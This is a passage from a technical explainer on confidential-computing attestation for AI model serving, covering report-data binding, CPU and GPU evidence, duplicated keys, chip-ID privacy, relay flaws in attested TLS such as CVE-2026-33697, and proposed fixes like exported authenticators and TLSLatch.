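*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) notes that AMD's firmware signs the report data without interpreting it. Valid evidence therefore does not show where or how the key was generated, or whether anyone else has a copy. A program could even submit the hash of another machine's public key. The verifier can exclude that by requiring a signature made with the matching private key. To rule out copies, the verifier has to rely on the measured software to generate the key pair itself and never export the private key.

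The verifier must also check the report data. On AMD hardware, the operator's host system can request a report about a virtual machine without the machine taking part. This report contains the correct MEASUREMENT and REPORT_ID, but the firmware fills REPORT_DATA with zeros. A verifier that checked only the measurement would accept this report.

### Why the message needs a purpose label

Messages A and B come from the same virtual machine running the same image, so the launch measurement does not distinguish them. Both can also contain the same D, although the machine has already loaded those weights when it sends message A and is only requesting their key when it sends message B.

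Suppose the serving program used the same hash formula for capability attestations and weight-access requests, without a label to distinguish them. The operator could get a nonce from the key broker and pass it to the program as if a customer had sent it. The program would return an ordinary capability attestation, which the operator could forward to the broker as a weight-access request. The hash would match, and the broker would release the key to a machine that had not requested it.

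The broker encrypts the key for $pk$, so the operator cannot read it directly. But the private key for message A may be in the program that answers customers over the internet. That program is the easiest part of the machine to attack and does not need to handle weight keys. The opposite substitution would mislead the bank, because a machine that had only requested D would appear to be running it.

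With labels, the two values are

$$r_A = \mathrm{SHA512}(\text{"capability-attestation"} \,\|\, N \,\|\, \mathrm{SHA256}(pk) \,\|\, D)$$

$$r_B = \mathrm{SHA512}(\text{"weight-access-request"} \,\|\, N \,\|\, \mathrm{SHA256}(pk) \,\|\, D)$$

The broker always computes $r_B$, so if the operator forwards a capability attestation, the evidence contains $r_A$ and the comparison fails. To pass, the operator would have to find two different inputs with the same SHA-512 hash. This protection works only if the measured software chooses the label itself. If the person asking for evidence could choose the label, the operator would request the one that the broker expects.

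### Joining processor and GPU evidence

The formula above covers only the virtual machine, but most of the model's computation takes place on GPUs. Schambach and colleagues describe how an Nvidia GPU proves what it is:

1. Software in the virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce.
2. The GPU puts the nonce and its measurements into a report and signs it with an attestation key that it generated at boot.
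3. A device identity key, built into the GPU, vouches for the attestation key, and certificates connect the device identity key to Nvidia.
4. The verifier appraises the report as it does processor evidence, using Nvidia's reference values for the driver and firmware that the report identifies.

The GPU's report contains nothing about the virtual machine, and the processor's evidence contains nothing about the GPU. A verifier that checks them separately can confirm that the virtual machine and the GPU are both genuine, but not that they are even in the same building.

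An operator could run the correct image in a protected virtual machine, attach a GPU with its confidential mode switched off, and submit a GPU report from another server. If the image did not test its own GPU, the processor and GPU checks would both pass, and the operator could read the weights and prompts in the GPU's memory. The operator could also attach a properly configured GPU to an ordinary server and supply processor evidence taken from another machine or forged with a stolen attestation key. The operator could then read the prompts before they reached the GPU.

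Nvidia's own attestation service checks the GPU report together with the processor's measurements. One way to make the link cryptographic is for the virtual machine to derive each GPU's nonce from its own identity:

$$n_i = \mathrm{SHA256}(\text{"gpu"} \,\|\, N \,\|\, \mathrm{SHA256}(pk) \,\|\, i)$$

It then includes the $k$ reports that come back, $G_1$ to $G_k$, in its own report data:

$$r = \mathrm{SHA512}(\ell \,\|\, N \,\|\, \mathrm{SHA256}(pk) \,\|\, D \,\|\, \mathrm{SHA256}(G_1 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, G_k))$$

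The nonces show that the GPUs answered challenges made for this virtual machine, and the hash of the reports shows which answers the machine accepted. Together they stop the operator from combining a processor report with GPU reports from unrelated exchanges.

The GPUs' reports do not prove that the GPUs are in the same server, because software in the virtual machine could forward $n_i$ to a distant GPU. The verifier again depends on the measured software to obtain each report from the same GPU with which it shares the encryption keys for the model's data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a suitable arrangement, in which each GPU has its own encrypted session with the virtual machine and releases the session keys only after the attestation chain has passed the check.

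GPU evidence can also be older than processor evidence. According to Nvidia, attestation typically happens once, at startup, so the software may answer each new nonce with stored GPU reports. The nonces $n_i$ prevent this because they depend on $N$, but the machine then has to query every GPU for every challenge.

### Listing every GPU

Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 397 billion parameters on eight GPUs inside one virtual machine. At one byte per parameter, its weights fill 397 gigabytes. Each GPU has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the weights alone need at least three. Evidence for such an instance has to include:

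- the number of GPUs that the software uses, and how it divides the model among them;
- for each GPU, the certificate for its device identity key, its firmware and driver measurements, and its answer to its own nonce;
- whether each GPU is in confidential mode;
- whether the GPUs encrypt the links between them, which Nvidia's current server models support for up to eight.

The verifier has to check that it has received a report for every GPU and that all the device identities are different. Without the second check, one genuine GPU could answer all eight nonces while seven unprotected ones did most of the computation. Even one missing report matters because, if the software divides this model evenly, each GPU holds about 50 gigabytes of weights and processes intermediate results that depend on the customers' prompts.

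A model that runs across several servers needs such a list for each server, and each virtual machine has to include the others' public keys in its signed data. Otherwise the bank would know about only the server that answers it.

### How two instances can share one key

The public key identifies one instance only while one instance holds the private key. Several ordinary operations can change that.

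Some programs save their key pair to disk so that they keep their identity after a restart. They encrypt the file with a sealing key that the processor derives. AMD's firmware derives this key from a root key, which can be unique to the chip. It always mixes in the privilege level, the host data and the key that signed the image, and the program can also have it include the measurement and version numbers. REPORT_ID is not an input. If an operator copies the disk and launches a second virtual machine from the same image, on the same processor and with the same host data, both machines therefore get the same sealing key and can decrypt the same private key.

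A copied file sealed with a key derived from the chip's own key cannot be decrypted on a different processor. This protection is lost if the program instead uses a root key supplied by migration software, because that key can move with the virtual machine to another server. The simplest defence against copied disks is to generate a new key pair at each launch and never save it.

In a rollback, the operator restarts a machine from an old disk instead of using a second one. If the disk is from yesterday, any saved key pair that the program has replaced since then comes back into use. The old file still decrypts correctly, so encryption does not reveal the rollback. The program can detect it by comparing its state with a counter that the operator cannot turn back, such as one that the key broker keeps.

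A snapshot of a running machine's memory would include the private key. Host software normally cannot make a usable snapshot, because the processor encrypts the memory. The hardware also detects tampering such as replay and remapping, according to Asad and Grunseid. Migration, however, is an authorised way to copy memory. AMD's firmware exports a virtual machine's state only if the machine or its migration agent, if it has one, requests it. A migration agent is a separate protected machine that handles such moves.

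In the ordinary mode, the firmware then prevents the original from running again on the old server. In a faster mode, the firmware lets the original keep running and relies on a helper program inside the virtual machine to shut the original down once the move is complete. If the helper fails, two virtual machines keep running with the same private key.

AMD's firmware gives the moved machine a new REPORT_ID, so a verifier that stores the REPORT_ID alongside each public key can detect the change. Every legitimate migration also changes the REPORT_ID, so the verifier still has to find out whether the original has stopped. The measured software can make this easier by requesting a report about itself after any interruption. If the REPORT_ID is different, the software can discard the old key pair and generate another, so that the original keeps the old key and the copy has a new one.

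Intel's *TD Migration Application Binary Interface (ABI) Reference* (2026) covers migration for TDX. TDX has no REPORT_ID for the verifier to compare, so the verifier would have to look for a change of processor. Alternatively, a verifier can refuse machines that allow migration. On AMD hardware, REPORT_ID_MA shows whether a machine has a migration agent. But a machine without an agent can still export itself, so the verifier also has to know that the measured software never exports the machine.

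Two instances can generate the same key without anyone copying it. A random number generator expands a secret starting value, so two machines that start from the same value produce the same keys. Sardar and colleagues list cloned or rolled-back generator state and too little randomness at startup among the causes. Software often relies on the processor for fresh randomness, but they cite a flaw (CVE-2025-62626) in AMD's Zen 5 processors. Some forms of RDSEED, the instruction that supplies random values, could signal success even when their output was not random enough. Sardar and colleagues do not claim that the flaw produced weak keys in any particular attestation system.

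Suppose a faulty generator has only $2^{32}$ possible starting values, all equally likely. If a provider launches 10,000 instances, the chance that some two of them have the same key is about

$$\frac{10{,}000^2}{2 \times 2^{32}} \approx 1.2\%$$

An attacker could find the private key of any instance without waiting for such a coincidence. At an assumed 100,000 keys a second, one computer could generate every possible key pair in about 12 hours. All the evidence would still pass verification, because the report data would contain the correct hash of the public key.

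Requiring every instance to register with one service exposes some of these duplicates. In Schambach and colleagues' design, the service checks the virtual machine and GPU evidence together, issues a signing key and marks both as attested. They say this guarantees that only one such virtual machine exists. It stops the operator from registering a second machine under the same entry, but not from copying the machine after registration, when the copy would already contain the signing key. Separate records kept by each customer are weaker still, because the operator can connect each customer to a different copy.

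### The privacy cost of chip identifiers

A chip ID is permanent, so anyone who collects evidence can recognise the same processor years later. Sakurai notes that attestation keys, unlike the chip ID, rotate with every update to the platform's security version. Each Nvidia GPU also has a permanent signing key, so evidence for a server with eight GPUs contains at least nine permanent identifiers.

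Customers can estimate how many machines a provider has by comparing the chip IDs in their evidence. If two customers each receive evidence from 100 machines chosen at random, and ten chip IDs appear on both lists, the provider has roughly $100 \times 100 / 10 = 1{,}000$ machines. The customers also learn which machines they share. An attacker can use chip IDs to follow a particular machine and, because the evidence includes firmware versions, to see how long it goes without an update.

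AMD lets the operator replace CHIP_ID with zeros. This alone does not hide the processor, because the usual signing key is also unique to the chip, so two reports that verify with the same public key came from the same processor. To hide the processor, the operator can instead use the VLEK, a signing key that AMD derives for a registered cloud provider. The verifier can then tell which provider runs the machine but not which processor signed the report. Another setting stops the firmware from using the chip's key. The firmware then fills the signature field with zeros, and the report no longer proves anything.

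Hiding the chip ID has a cost of its own. The verifier can no longer tell whether a migrated machine has changed processors, and it cannot use a certificate in which an owner vouches for particular chip IDs. A separate verifier can reduce this conflict by keeping the chip ID to itself and giving each customer a different pseudonym:

$$p_c = \mathrm{HMAC}(k_v,\ \text{chip ID} \,\|\, c)$$

HMAC is a hash that requires a secret key. Here $k_v$ is the verifier's key and $c$ identifies the customer. The bank can tell whether the same processor answers twice, but it cannot match its list of pseudonyms against another customer's. The bank must trust the verifier to compute the pseudonyms correctly.

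This arrangement works on the passport route. On the background-check route, the bank would see the chip ID unless the attester encrypted the evidence for the verifier. For message A, the bank usually doesn't need a permanent identifier, because it can recognise the instance by the instance's own public key until the instance restarts. A key broker has more reason to ask for the chip ID, since it may release weights only to processors on an approved list.

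## Tying the evidence to the connection

The bank can recognise the instance by its key, but this doesn't guarantee that the bank's encrypted connection ends at that instance. The provider's front server can relay the bank's nonce to a genuine instance and return fresh, valid evidence, while the bank's connection ends at the front server. The front server can then read the bank's prompts and answer them with a cheaper model.

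Channel binding is meant to prevent this. *A Holistic Approach for Trustworthy Distributed Systems with WebAssembly and TEEs* (2023) defines it as ensuring that the party on a secure connection is the one that underwent attestation. The evidence therefore has to contain a value unique to that connection. Most such connections use TLS, and protocol designers disagree about which value to include and when the chip should sign it.

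### How TLS sets up a connection

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, set out the opening exchange of TLS 1.3, called the handshake. With the bank as client and the instance as server, it goes as follows:

1. The bank sends a ClientHello, which contains a random value (the TLS nonce) and a key share $g^x$. It keeps $x$ secret.
2. The server replies with a ServerHello containing its own key share $g^y$. Both sides can now compute the secret $g^{xy}$, which someone who sees only the two shares cannot. They use it to encrypt the rest of the handshake, although neither yet knows who the other is.
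3. The server sends its certificate, which contains a public key $pk$, and a message called CertificateVerify, in which it signs the handshake so far with the matching private key.
4. The server sends a Finished message, a checksum over the handshake that only someone with the session's secrets can compute. The bank checks it and replies with its own.

The bank can send its first prompt after one round trip. Two of the secrets that the sides derive along the way matter here:

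$$\mathrm{htsc} = f_2(g^{xy},\ \text{hash of messages up to ServerHello})$$

$$\mathrm{atsc} = f_4(g^{xy},\ \text{hash of messages up to the server's Finished})$$

The key from htsc encrypts only the bank's Finished message. The key from atsc encrypts the bank's prompts, so that is the one an attacker would want.

The private key behind $pk$ signs the handshake but does not decrypt anything, so someone who steals it later cannot read recorded traffic. To exploit the key, the thief has to take part in a handshake, send their own key share, and sign with the stolen key.

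### Attesting before, during or after the handshake

If the chip signs the evidence before the handshake, the server can reuse it for many connections. Intel's RA-TLS works this way. Its designers put the evidence in the certificate to change the TLS library as little as possible, according to *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018). The client can check everything locally, and attestation adds no messages to the handshake. But the evidence cannot contain a nonce from a client that has not connected yet, so it may be old.

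Attestation during the handshake ensures that the evidence is recent. The client sends a nonce with its ClientHello, and the server has the chip sign it before sending the certificate. The client has to wait for the signature, but it can reject a bad machine before sending it any data.

Attestation after the handshake takes place inside the encrypted connection. It adds at least one round trip, and the client has to wait until the check succeeds before sending its data. However, the chip can sign a value that depends on the whole handshake, and the client can repeat the check later without reconnecting.

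| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the report data typically contains | Hash of $pk$ | A client nonce, usually with $pk$ | A nonce and a value derived from the finished handshake |
| Added delay per connection | None for signing | One chip signature | One chip signature and a further round trip |
| Repeating the check on an open connection | No | No, unless the protocol adds a later step | Yes |
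| Attacks that Sardar and colleagues list | Replay and diversion | Diversion and relay | None |

The empty entry in the last column deserves some caution because Sardar has a stake in the comparison. He is also one of the people behind the leading proposal for attestation after the handshake.

### Diversion: genuine evidence from the wrong server

Sardar and various co-authors have analysed these protocols with ProVerif, a program that searches a model of a protocol for attacks. *Misbinding Raw Public Keys to Identities in TLS* (2024) explains that the program assumes the attacker controls the network and can read, change and insert messages, but that encryption and signatures work perfectly. ProVerif can therefore find mistakes in the logic of a protocol, but not weak ciphers or programming errors.

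*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) compares the guarantees of RA-TLS and TLS-a with those of ordinary TLS. TLS-a, a draft that Hannes Tschofenig and others had brought to the IETF, attests during the handshake and adds freshness. An ordinary server certificate connects a public key to a long-term identity, such as the provider's domain name. Both attested protocols send the evidence in place of that certificate and sign the handshake with a short-lived key, so the client learns what software the server runs but no longer checks whose server it is.

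Diversion therefore works without breaking any TEE, because another machine that runs the same software can present valid evidence of its own. An attacker who has compromised one TEE can also read the bank's data. Sardar and colleagues conclude that a single compromised TEE anywhere in the world could break the security of all attested TLS connections. Their conclusion applies to clients that accept any genuine chip, but not to clients that accept only listed processors or that also check an ordinary certificate.

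Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues had already reported in 2025, in *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*, that version 8 of TLS-a breaks server authentication. They proposed attesting after the handshake instead. A smaller repair is to keep the ordinary certificate check and also require the evidence. This ties the connection to the provider's name, but the bank needs separate proof of which building the hardware is in and who owns it.

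### Relay: seven values that designers have tried

The second study starts from a model in which the diversion problem is already fixed. It asks whether an attacker can still make the bank accept evidence from a machine other than the one it is talking to. Sardar and colleagues modelled the server as the attester and tried seven values for the report data. For each they tested one condition, which they call correlation:

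$$\mathrm{Client}(ev, k_1) \wedge \mathrm{Server}(ev, k_2) \;\rightarrow\; k_1 = k_2$$

If the client accepts evidence $ev$ on a connection with secret $k_1$, and the attester produced $ev$ on a connection with secret $k_2$, the two secrets must be equal. This condition gives three goals, one for each secret it can refer to: $g^{xy}$ (G1), the client's handshake secret htsc (G2), and the application secret atsc (G3). G3 implies G2, and G2 implies G1, because each later secret depends on more of the handshake.

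The early exporter in the table is a value that both sides compute from the ClientHello alone. Sardar and colleagues reported the results in September 2026 in their draft arguing against attestation during the handshake. The table combines the users listed in two versions of that draft.

| Value in the report data | Used by | G1 | G2 | G3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, original specification | Fails | Fails | Fails |
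| Separate attestation nonce | None listed | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Early exporter | None listed | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Server's public key $pk$ | None listed | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Attestation nonce and $pk$ | Contrast, Cocos AI, an industry proof of concept, Meta's updated specification | Fails | Fails | Fails |
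| Attestation nonce, $pk$ and early exporter | TLS-a, version 6 | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| The researchers' own proposal | None listed | Holds | Holds | Fails |

Every value used in a listed product fails all three goals. However, the attacks behind the word "fails" need very different resources.

If the report data contain only a nonce, the attacker does not need a stolen key. The attacker's machine accepts the bank's connection, opens its own connection to a genuine instance, and sends the bank's nonce over it. The instance returns evidence containing that nonce, which the attacker forwards to the bank. The attacker can sign the handshake with its own key because nothing in the evidence identifies which key should be used.

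If the evidence also contains $pk$, this attack fails, because the attacker cannot sign the handshake with the instance's private key. To relay the evidence, the attacker has to obtain that key. Sardar and colleagues give two ways this could happen. Someone outside the TEE may already have a copy, for instance because the operator supplies the key when the instance starts, or a flaw in the code may leak it.

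The early exporter does better because the ClientHello contains $g^x$. If the attacker puts its own key share into a new ClientHello, the exporter changes and the bank rejects the evidence. If the attacker forwards the bank's ClientHello unchanged, the instance encrypts its certificate and evidence under $g^{xy}$, which the attacker does not know. But the exporter is fixed before the server replies, so it cannot cover the later messages that htsc and atsc depend on.

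The three goals concern agreement between two ends, and failing one does not necessarily let an attacker read anything. In both attacks above, the attacker can read the traffic because the bank has agreed on its session keys with the attacker's machine. A value that satisfies G1 makes this harder, since someone who does not know $g^{xy}$ cannot compute either traffic key. Sardar and colleagues still classify all seven values as vulnerable to relay.

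The model is also limited to handshakes in which only the server proves its identity and which don't start from a key the parties already share. Sardar and colleagues make no claims about other configurations. One of these matters for message B, because a virtual machine that asks a key broker for a weight key is normally the client on that connection, which makes the client the attester. The broker also encrypts the weight key for the public key in the evidence, so a machine that only relays the exchange can't decrypt the key it receives.

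### Does the evidence have to contain a shared secret?

According to Sardar and colleagues, the core problem is that these protocols bind the evidence to a peer that has not yet authenticated itself. Nonces and public keys are not secret, so an attacker can copy them from one connection to another, and the genuine instance will sign them on either. A secret that the bank shares with one endpoint differs on every connection. If the evidence contains a value derived from that secret, the evidence from the attacker's connection to the instance will not match the bank's connection to the attacker.

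Their proposal adds such a value and changes the CertificateVerify message to include it, which achieves G2. They doubt that attestation during the handshake can reach G3 without further assumptions. The likely obstacle is that the application secret, atsc, depends on a hash of all messages up to the server's Finished. These include the certificate message that carries the evidence, so evidence containing a value derived from atsc would have to exist before the chip could sign it.

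The researchers treat a shared secret as necessary for preventing relay, but their own table supports a weaker conclusion, at least for G1, the lowest level. In their model, the early exporter satisfies G1 even though it depends only on the ClientHello, which is sent unencrypted. A public value can apparently be enough if only the genuine instance knows the corresponding secret and the instance must use that secret to complete the handshake. TLSLatch, the repair described below, relies on the same idea.

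### CVE-2026-33697 and the affected products

CVE-2026-33697 is the public identifier of the relay flaw in Cocos AI, a platform on which several parties can run computations on their combined data without showing the data to each other. In Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, the platform's developers describe their protocol in detail. For every command, the client generates a 64-byte nonce and sends it in the field that normally contains the server's domain name. The program inside the protected virtual machine creates a new key pair, computes

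$$r = \mathrm{SHA3\text{-}512}(pk \,\|\, N)$$

and has the chip sign $r$. It puts the evidence into a certificate. The client recomputes $r$, verifies the chip's signature and compares the measurements with its policy.

The developers acknowledge that nothing in this exchange ties the evidence to the session. They also mention that because the certificate may be self-signed, the client turns off the standard certificate check and relies entirely on custom code, so a bug in that code could leave the connection unverified.

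Sardar and colleagues give the following timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | The researchers report the flaw to a vendor |
| 14 December 2025 | The vendor acknowledges it |
| 11 January 2026 | The researchers inform the IETF |
| 27 February 2026 | Cocos AI's developers announce the flaw publicly |
| 23 and 26 March 2026 | Cocos AI publishes an advisory, and the CVE entry follows |
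| 22 and 23 July 2026 | Maintainers archive the industry proof of concept, and the TLS-a authors withdraw their draft |
| 29 July 2026 | Edgeless Systems publishes an advisory for Contrast |
| 3 and 4 September 2026 | Privasys publishes five advisories, then moves two of its libraries to attestation after the handshake |

Contrast runs containers (packaged programs) inside protected virtual machines. Edgeless Systems confirmed in the title of its advisory that Contrast's remote attestation "is susceptible to relay attacks". The proof of concept came from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. Advisories from Privasys, which makes software for running programs in TEEs, also concern evidence that was not tied to the TLS session.

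Private Processing is Meta's system for running AI features on WhatsApp messages inside TEEs. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed it before the relay study. Miladinovic and colleagues report that the review used no formal methods and did not find the attack. Sardar and colleagues list no published advisory from Meta. In their draft of 5 September, they still classified Private Processing as tying its evidence to the TLS nonce alone. In a later version, they classify Meta's "updated spec" as tying it to the combination of attestation nonce and public key. If that entry is right, Meta has closed the attack that needs no stolen key, and a relay now requires the server's private key. In the same version, they name Private Processing and Contrast as the remaining implementations that attest during the handshake, and consider both still vulnerable.

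### How serious the flaw is

The original CVE entry is narrower than some of the later claims. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) describes a vulnerability in Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on both AMD and Intel hardware, that may let an attacker extract the ephemeral TLS private key. It rates the potential technical impact as total, but records no known exploitation and says that attackers cannot automate the attack. CVEfeed's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* gives a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 and explains that an attacker needs only the key to relay or divert a session.

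Cocos AI creates the key pair only after the client's nonce arrives, and uses it for one connection. An attacker therefore has to predict the key or extract it while the client waits for the handshake to finish. A server that keeps one key for months is more exposed, because a single leak lets an attacker relay fresh evidence on every later connection.

Miladinovic and colleagues argue that an attacker must both break the TEE's memory isolation and intercept the network connection, and that the guarantees remain valuable for many uses. They concede that the protocol's security depends entirely on the private key staying inside the TEE, and they cite attacks that have extracted secrets from TEEs. But an attacker who can read the key from protected memory can probably also read the prompts or session keys there, in which case no channel binding helps. Better binding helps most when the signing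 key leaks by some other route, such as a disk, a provisioning system or a poor random number generator.

Sardar and colleagues make a stronger claim in a draft that they submitted to the IETF as individuals and that no IETF group has approved. They say attestation during the handshake fails in practice "even without physical access". This is consistent with the CVE entry, since software can leak a key without anyone opening the server. But where the evidence contains $pk$, an attacker still needs a leaked key.

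The draft counts 14 published entries, with scores from 6.3 to between 9 and 10. This makes the problem look broader than it is. Three of the entries describe the same flaw in Cocos AI, once in the developers' advisory and once each in the international and European databases. Five more describe one kind of flaw in different Privasys packages. The highest scores also belong to other problems, judging by the advisories' titles:

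- An entry scored between 9.0 and 10.0 concerns policies in Contrast that miss some substitutions of software images.
- An entry scored 9.1 concerns Cocos AI accepting evidence on AMD hardware with empty or missing report data.
- Another entry scored 9.1 concerns the code in Cocos AI that verifies Intel evidence, which allowed evidence to be attached to the wrong session.

The empty report data reflect a failure to perform a check that the protocol requires, and the image policies have little to do with when attestation happens. An implementation that attests after the handshake could contain the same mistakes. The researchers' forecast of 26 further entries has a similar problem. They say developers have confirmed eight of them, and they describe the scores as preliminary estimates still under review.

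They also compare the score of 7.5 with scores of 2.5 to 5.9 for several hardware attacks, but this does not establish their conclusion that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. Two of the hardware attacks in their list have no score, because the chip makers issued announcements rather than CVE entries. They also note that Heartbleed, a bug in a TLS library, had a score of 7.5. Heartbleed let strangers read a server's memory over the internet, whereas the Cocos AI attack requires a key already taken out of protected memory.

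The relay attack is well supported. Sardar and colleagues published their ProVerif models, the ESORICS conference accepted the paper after peer review, and several developers confirmed the flaw in their own products. The researchers also report that IETF participants reproduced the results, some with their own models. The researchers have not published working exploit code. They also say Germany's Federal Office for Information Security confirmed the finding, but this is less convincing because the statement they quote is about digital sovereignty and dependence on outside identity and key management, and does not mention relay.

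SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* went further than the evidence by describing a weakness in how confidential computing proves trust. Van Lare (2026) replied in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the flaw lies in one way of binding attestation to a network connection and leaves the hardware's root of trust intact. He is a vice president at Anjuna, which sells a competing design that it says already avoids the problem. However, his account on this point matches the ProVerif model, in which the attack succeeds even though the chip's signatures remain sound.

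### The case for attesting during the handshake

With attestation during the handshake, the client learns whether attestation succeeded before any application data can flow. Miladinovic and colleagues name the loss of this protection as the main drawback of attesting later, when the first application data would flow before attestation is complete. For the bank, a single early prompt could contain the records it wants to protect. A TLS library can enforce the early check by refusing to complete the handshake, while a later check depends on every application waiting for it.

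Sardar and colleagues answer that an application can run the attestation round as soon as the connection exists. Most uses need repeated checks, so a protocol needs attestation after the handshake even if it also attests during it. In their view, attesting during the handshake as well only adds complexity, and they know of no extra security property it provides. They also object that producing and checking the chip's signature slows the handshake, which an attacker can exploit.

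After withdrawing TLS-a, several of the people who wrote it continued with a successor by Yaron Sheffer, Ionuț Mihalcea and others, which keeps early attestation but uses a new binding value and adds later attestation for repeated checks. This would let the bank reject an unsuitable machine at once and check it again during a long session. Sardar and colleagues say that the new value still allows relay because it contains no shared secret, but they accept that the later checks may prevent it. Even then, a client would be exposed between the handshake and the first of these checks unless it held back its data, and waiting would lose the speed that the early check was meant to provide.

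If the bank controls the client program, it can make the program wait for one more exchange, and the stronger binding is worth the delay. If the bank has to use an application that sends data as soon as the TLS handshake completes, an early check that includes $pk$ is better than none, as long as the key never leaves the TEE.

### Attesting afterwards with exported authenticators

An exported authenticator lets one side of an open TLS connection present an additional certificate and prove that it belongs to that connection. The feature already exists in TLS. The proposal known as EXPAT, which Sardar and Thomas Fossati have worked on, uses it to carry evidence. In outline, the exchange works like this:

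1. The bank and the server complete an ordinary handshake, in which the bank can check the provider's domain name.
2. The bank sends a request with a new nonce $N$.
3. The serving program derives a value $E$ from the secrets of the connection and puts it in the report data, and the chip signs.
4. The program returns a certificate containing the evidence, a signature, and a checksum made with a key that it also derived from the connection.
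5. The bank derives $E$ on its own side and compares.

With the notation used for the instance's key, the report data could be

$$r = \mathrm{SHA512}(\ell \,\|\, N \,\|\, E \,\|\, \mathrm{SHA256}(pk) \,\|\, D)$$

TLS derives $E$ from $g^{xy}$ and all messages up to the server's Finished, the same inputs it uses for atsc. Suppose an attacker has stolen the instance's private key and relays the exchange. The bank's connection to the attacker gives $E_1$, and the attacker's connection to the instance gives $E_2$. The chip signs $E_2$ but the bank expects $E_1$, so the check fails despite the stolen key.

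The value $E$ has to be in the signed report data. If the evidence contained only $pk$ and $N$, the attacker could obtain it from the instance, put it into a new authenticator for the bank's connection, and sign that with the stolen key. The serving program must also compute $E$ from its own connection. If it accepted a value from outside, the attacker could submit $E_1$.

Sardar and colleagues say they believe this method can satisfy G3 on its own. They are more cautious here than about the other designs, which they report having proved insecure. Privasys chose attestation after the handshake as its fix. Cocos AI's developers planned to adopt the researchers' CertificateVerify change first and explore attestation after the handshake in the long term.

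### TLSLatch and the server's key share

Many existing services cannot easily adopt a new TLS library. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes TLSLatch, which leaves the service and its library unchanged. An observer in the protected virtual machine watches the handshake and records the server's key share $Y = g^y$. The chip then signs evidence that contains

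$$b = H(\mathrm{Encode}(\text{server-role tag},\ \text{group},\ Y))$$

where the group is the mathematical setting that the two sides agreed on for the key exchange. The client takes $Y$ from the ServerHello that it received, computes $b$ and compares.

The key share is public, so the observer does not need to extract a secret from the TLS library. An attacker can copy $Y$ and the evidence but cannot compute $g^{xy}$ without $y$ or $x$, so it cannot complete the handshake with the bank. If the attacker sends its own key share instead, $b$ no longer matches. A stolen signing key does not help in either case.

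The main difference from putting $pk$ in the evidence is that a server may keep its signing key for months, store it on disk or receive it from outside, whereas the TLS library normally creates $y$ for one handshake and then discards it. The key share is not among the seven values in the relay study, so the study's results do not show whether TLSLatch is secure.

The client needs some assurance about where $Y$ came from, because a program that asked the chip to sign any key share it was given would also have it sign an attacker's. TLSLatch therefore attests only a share that belongs to an active connection on the same virtual machine. The observer establishes which connection sent $Y$, and the client relies on the approved operating system and TLS library to generate $y$ properly and keep it inside the virtual machine. A library that reuses key shares to save time would weaken the guarantee,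 because $b$ contains nothing from the client and old evidence would match again each time a share was reused.

*PRA-TLS* (2026) describes a way to attest client applications that checks whether the program producing evidence is on the same machine as the TEE that received the verifier's request. A TEE next to that program encrypts the verifier's nonce with a key it derives from the hardware, and the TEE that received the request tries to decrypt it. Both TEEs derive the same key if they are on the same machine and use the same derivation conditions. If an attacker has forwarded the request to another machine, the keys differ and decryption fails. The check identifies a machine rather than a connection, so it would not expose a relay between two environments on one processor that derive the same key.

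### Where the IETF stands

The IETF has no finished standard for attested TLS. Work began in the TLS working group and then moved to a new group, SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport). According to Sardar (2026), who argued for its creation, SEAT is the first IETF working group with formal analysis in its charter.

The group is considering three proposals. EXPAT attests after the handshake. The successor to TLS-a combines early and later attestation, as does Nathanael Ritz's FACTS. Sardar and colleagues consider both combined designs vulnerable during the handshake. As of September 2026 the group had apparently not adopted any of the three drafts, since their file names still contained their authors' names, and an adopted draft would normally have the group's name.

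SEAT discussed the relay attacks at its March 2026 meeting and the binding properties of EXPAT in Vienna on 21 July. The TLS-a draft was withdrawn two days later. A provider that deploys attested TLS today has to choose a binding that may differ from the eventual standard. Its customers need to know which value the provider puts in the report data, because a label such as "attested TLS" covers both Meta's original nonce and a value derived from the finished handshake.

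## Tying a capability claim to the model that is running

Even when the bank's connection ends at a genuine instance, message A still contains two claims. The first is that an evaluator tested the weights with digest D at some earlier date and obtained result R. The second is that the instance answering the bank is running those weights now. The serving machine's hardware can support only the second claim, so the bank needs two signed statements and a way to link them.

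### Two statements joined on one digest

| Content | Evaluation statement | Running statement |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights digest D | Weights digest D′, computed by the serving program |
| Test | Digests of the question set and of the harness, the program that asks the questions and scores the answers | None |
| Settings | System prompt, sampling settings, tools, attempts per task | The settings in use now |
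| Outcome | Result R, with the number of tasks and runs | None |
| Time | Date of the test | The bank's nonce |
| Signer | The evaluator, or the protected environment that ran the test | The serving machine, which also vouches for the instance's public key |

In symbols, with $c_e$ and $c_a$ for digests of the two groups of settings and $t$ for the date of the test:

$$S_{\text{eval}} = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{evaluator}}(D,\ h_{\text{questions}},\ h_{\text{harness}},\ c_e,\ R,\ t)$$

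$$S_{\text{run}} = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{attester}}(\ell,\ N,\ pk,\ D',\ c_a)$$

The verifier joins them as follows:

1. It checks the evaluator's signature and confirms that the bank accepts this evaluator.
2. It compares the question and harness digests with those of evaluation E, and checks that R and $t$ satisfy the bank's policy.
3. It checks the running statement's nonce, its link to the connection and the measurement of the serving software.
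4. It checks that D = D′.
5. It compares the settings and rejects any difference that the policy doesn't allow.

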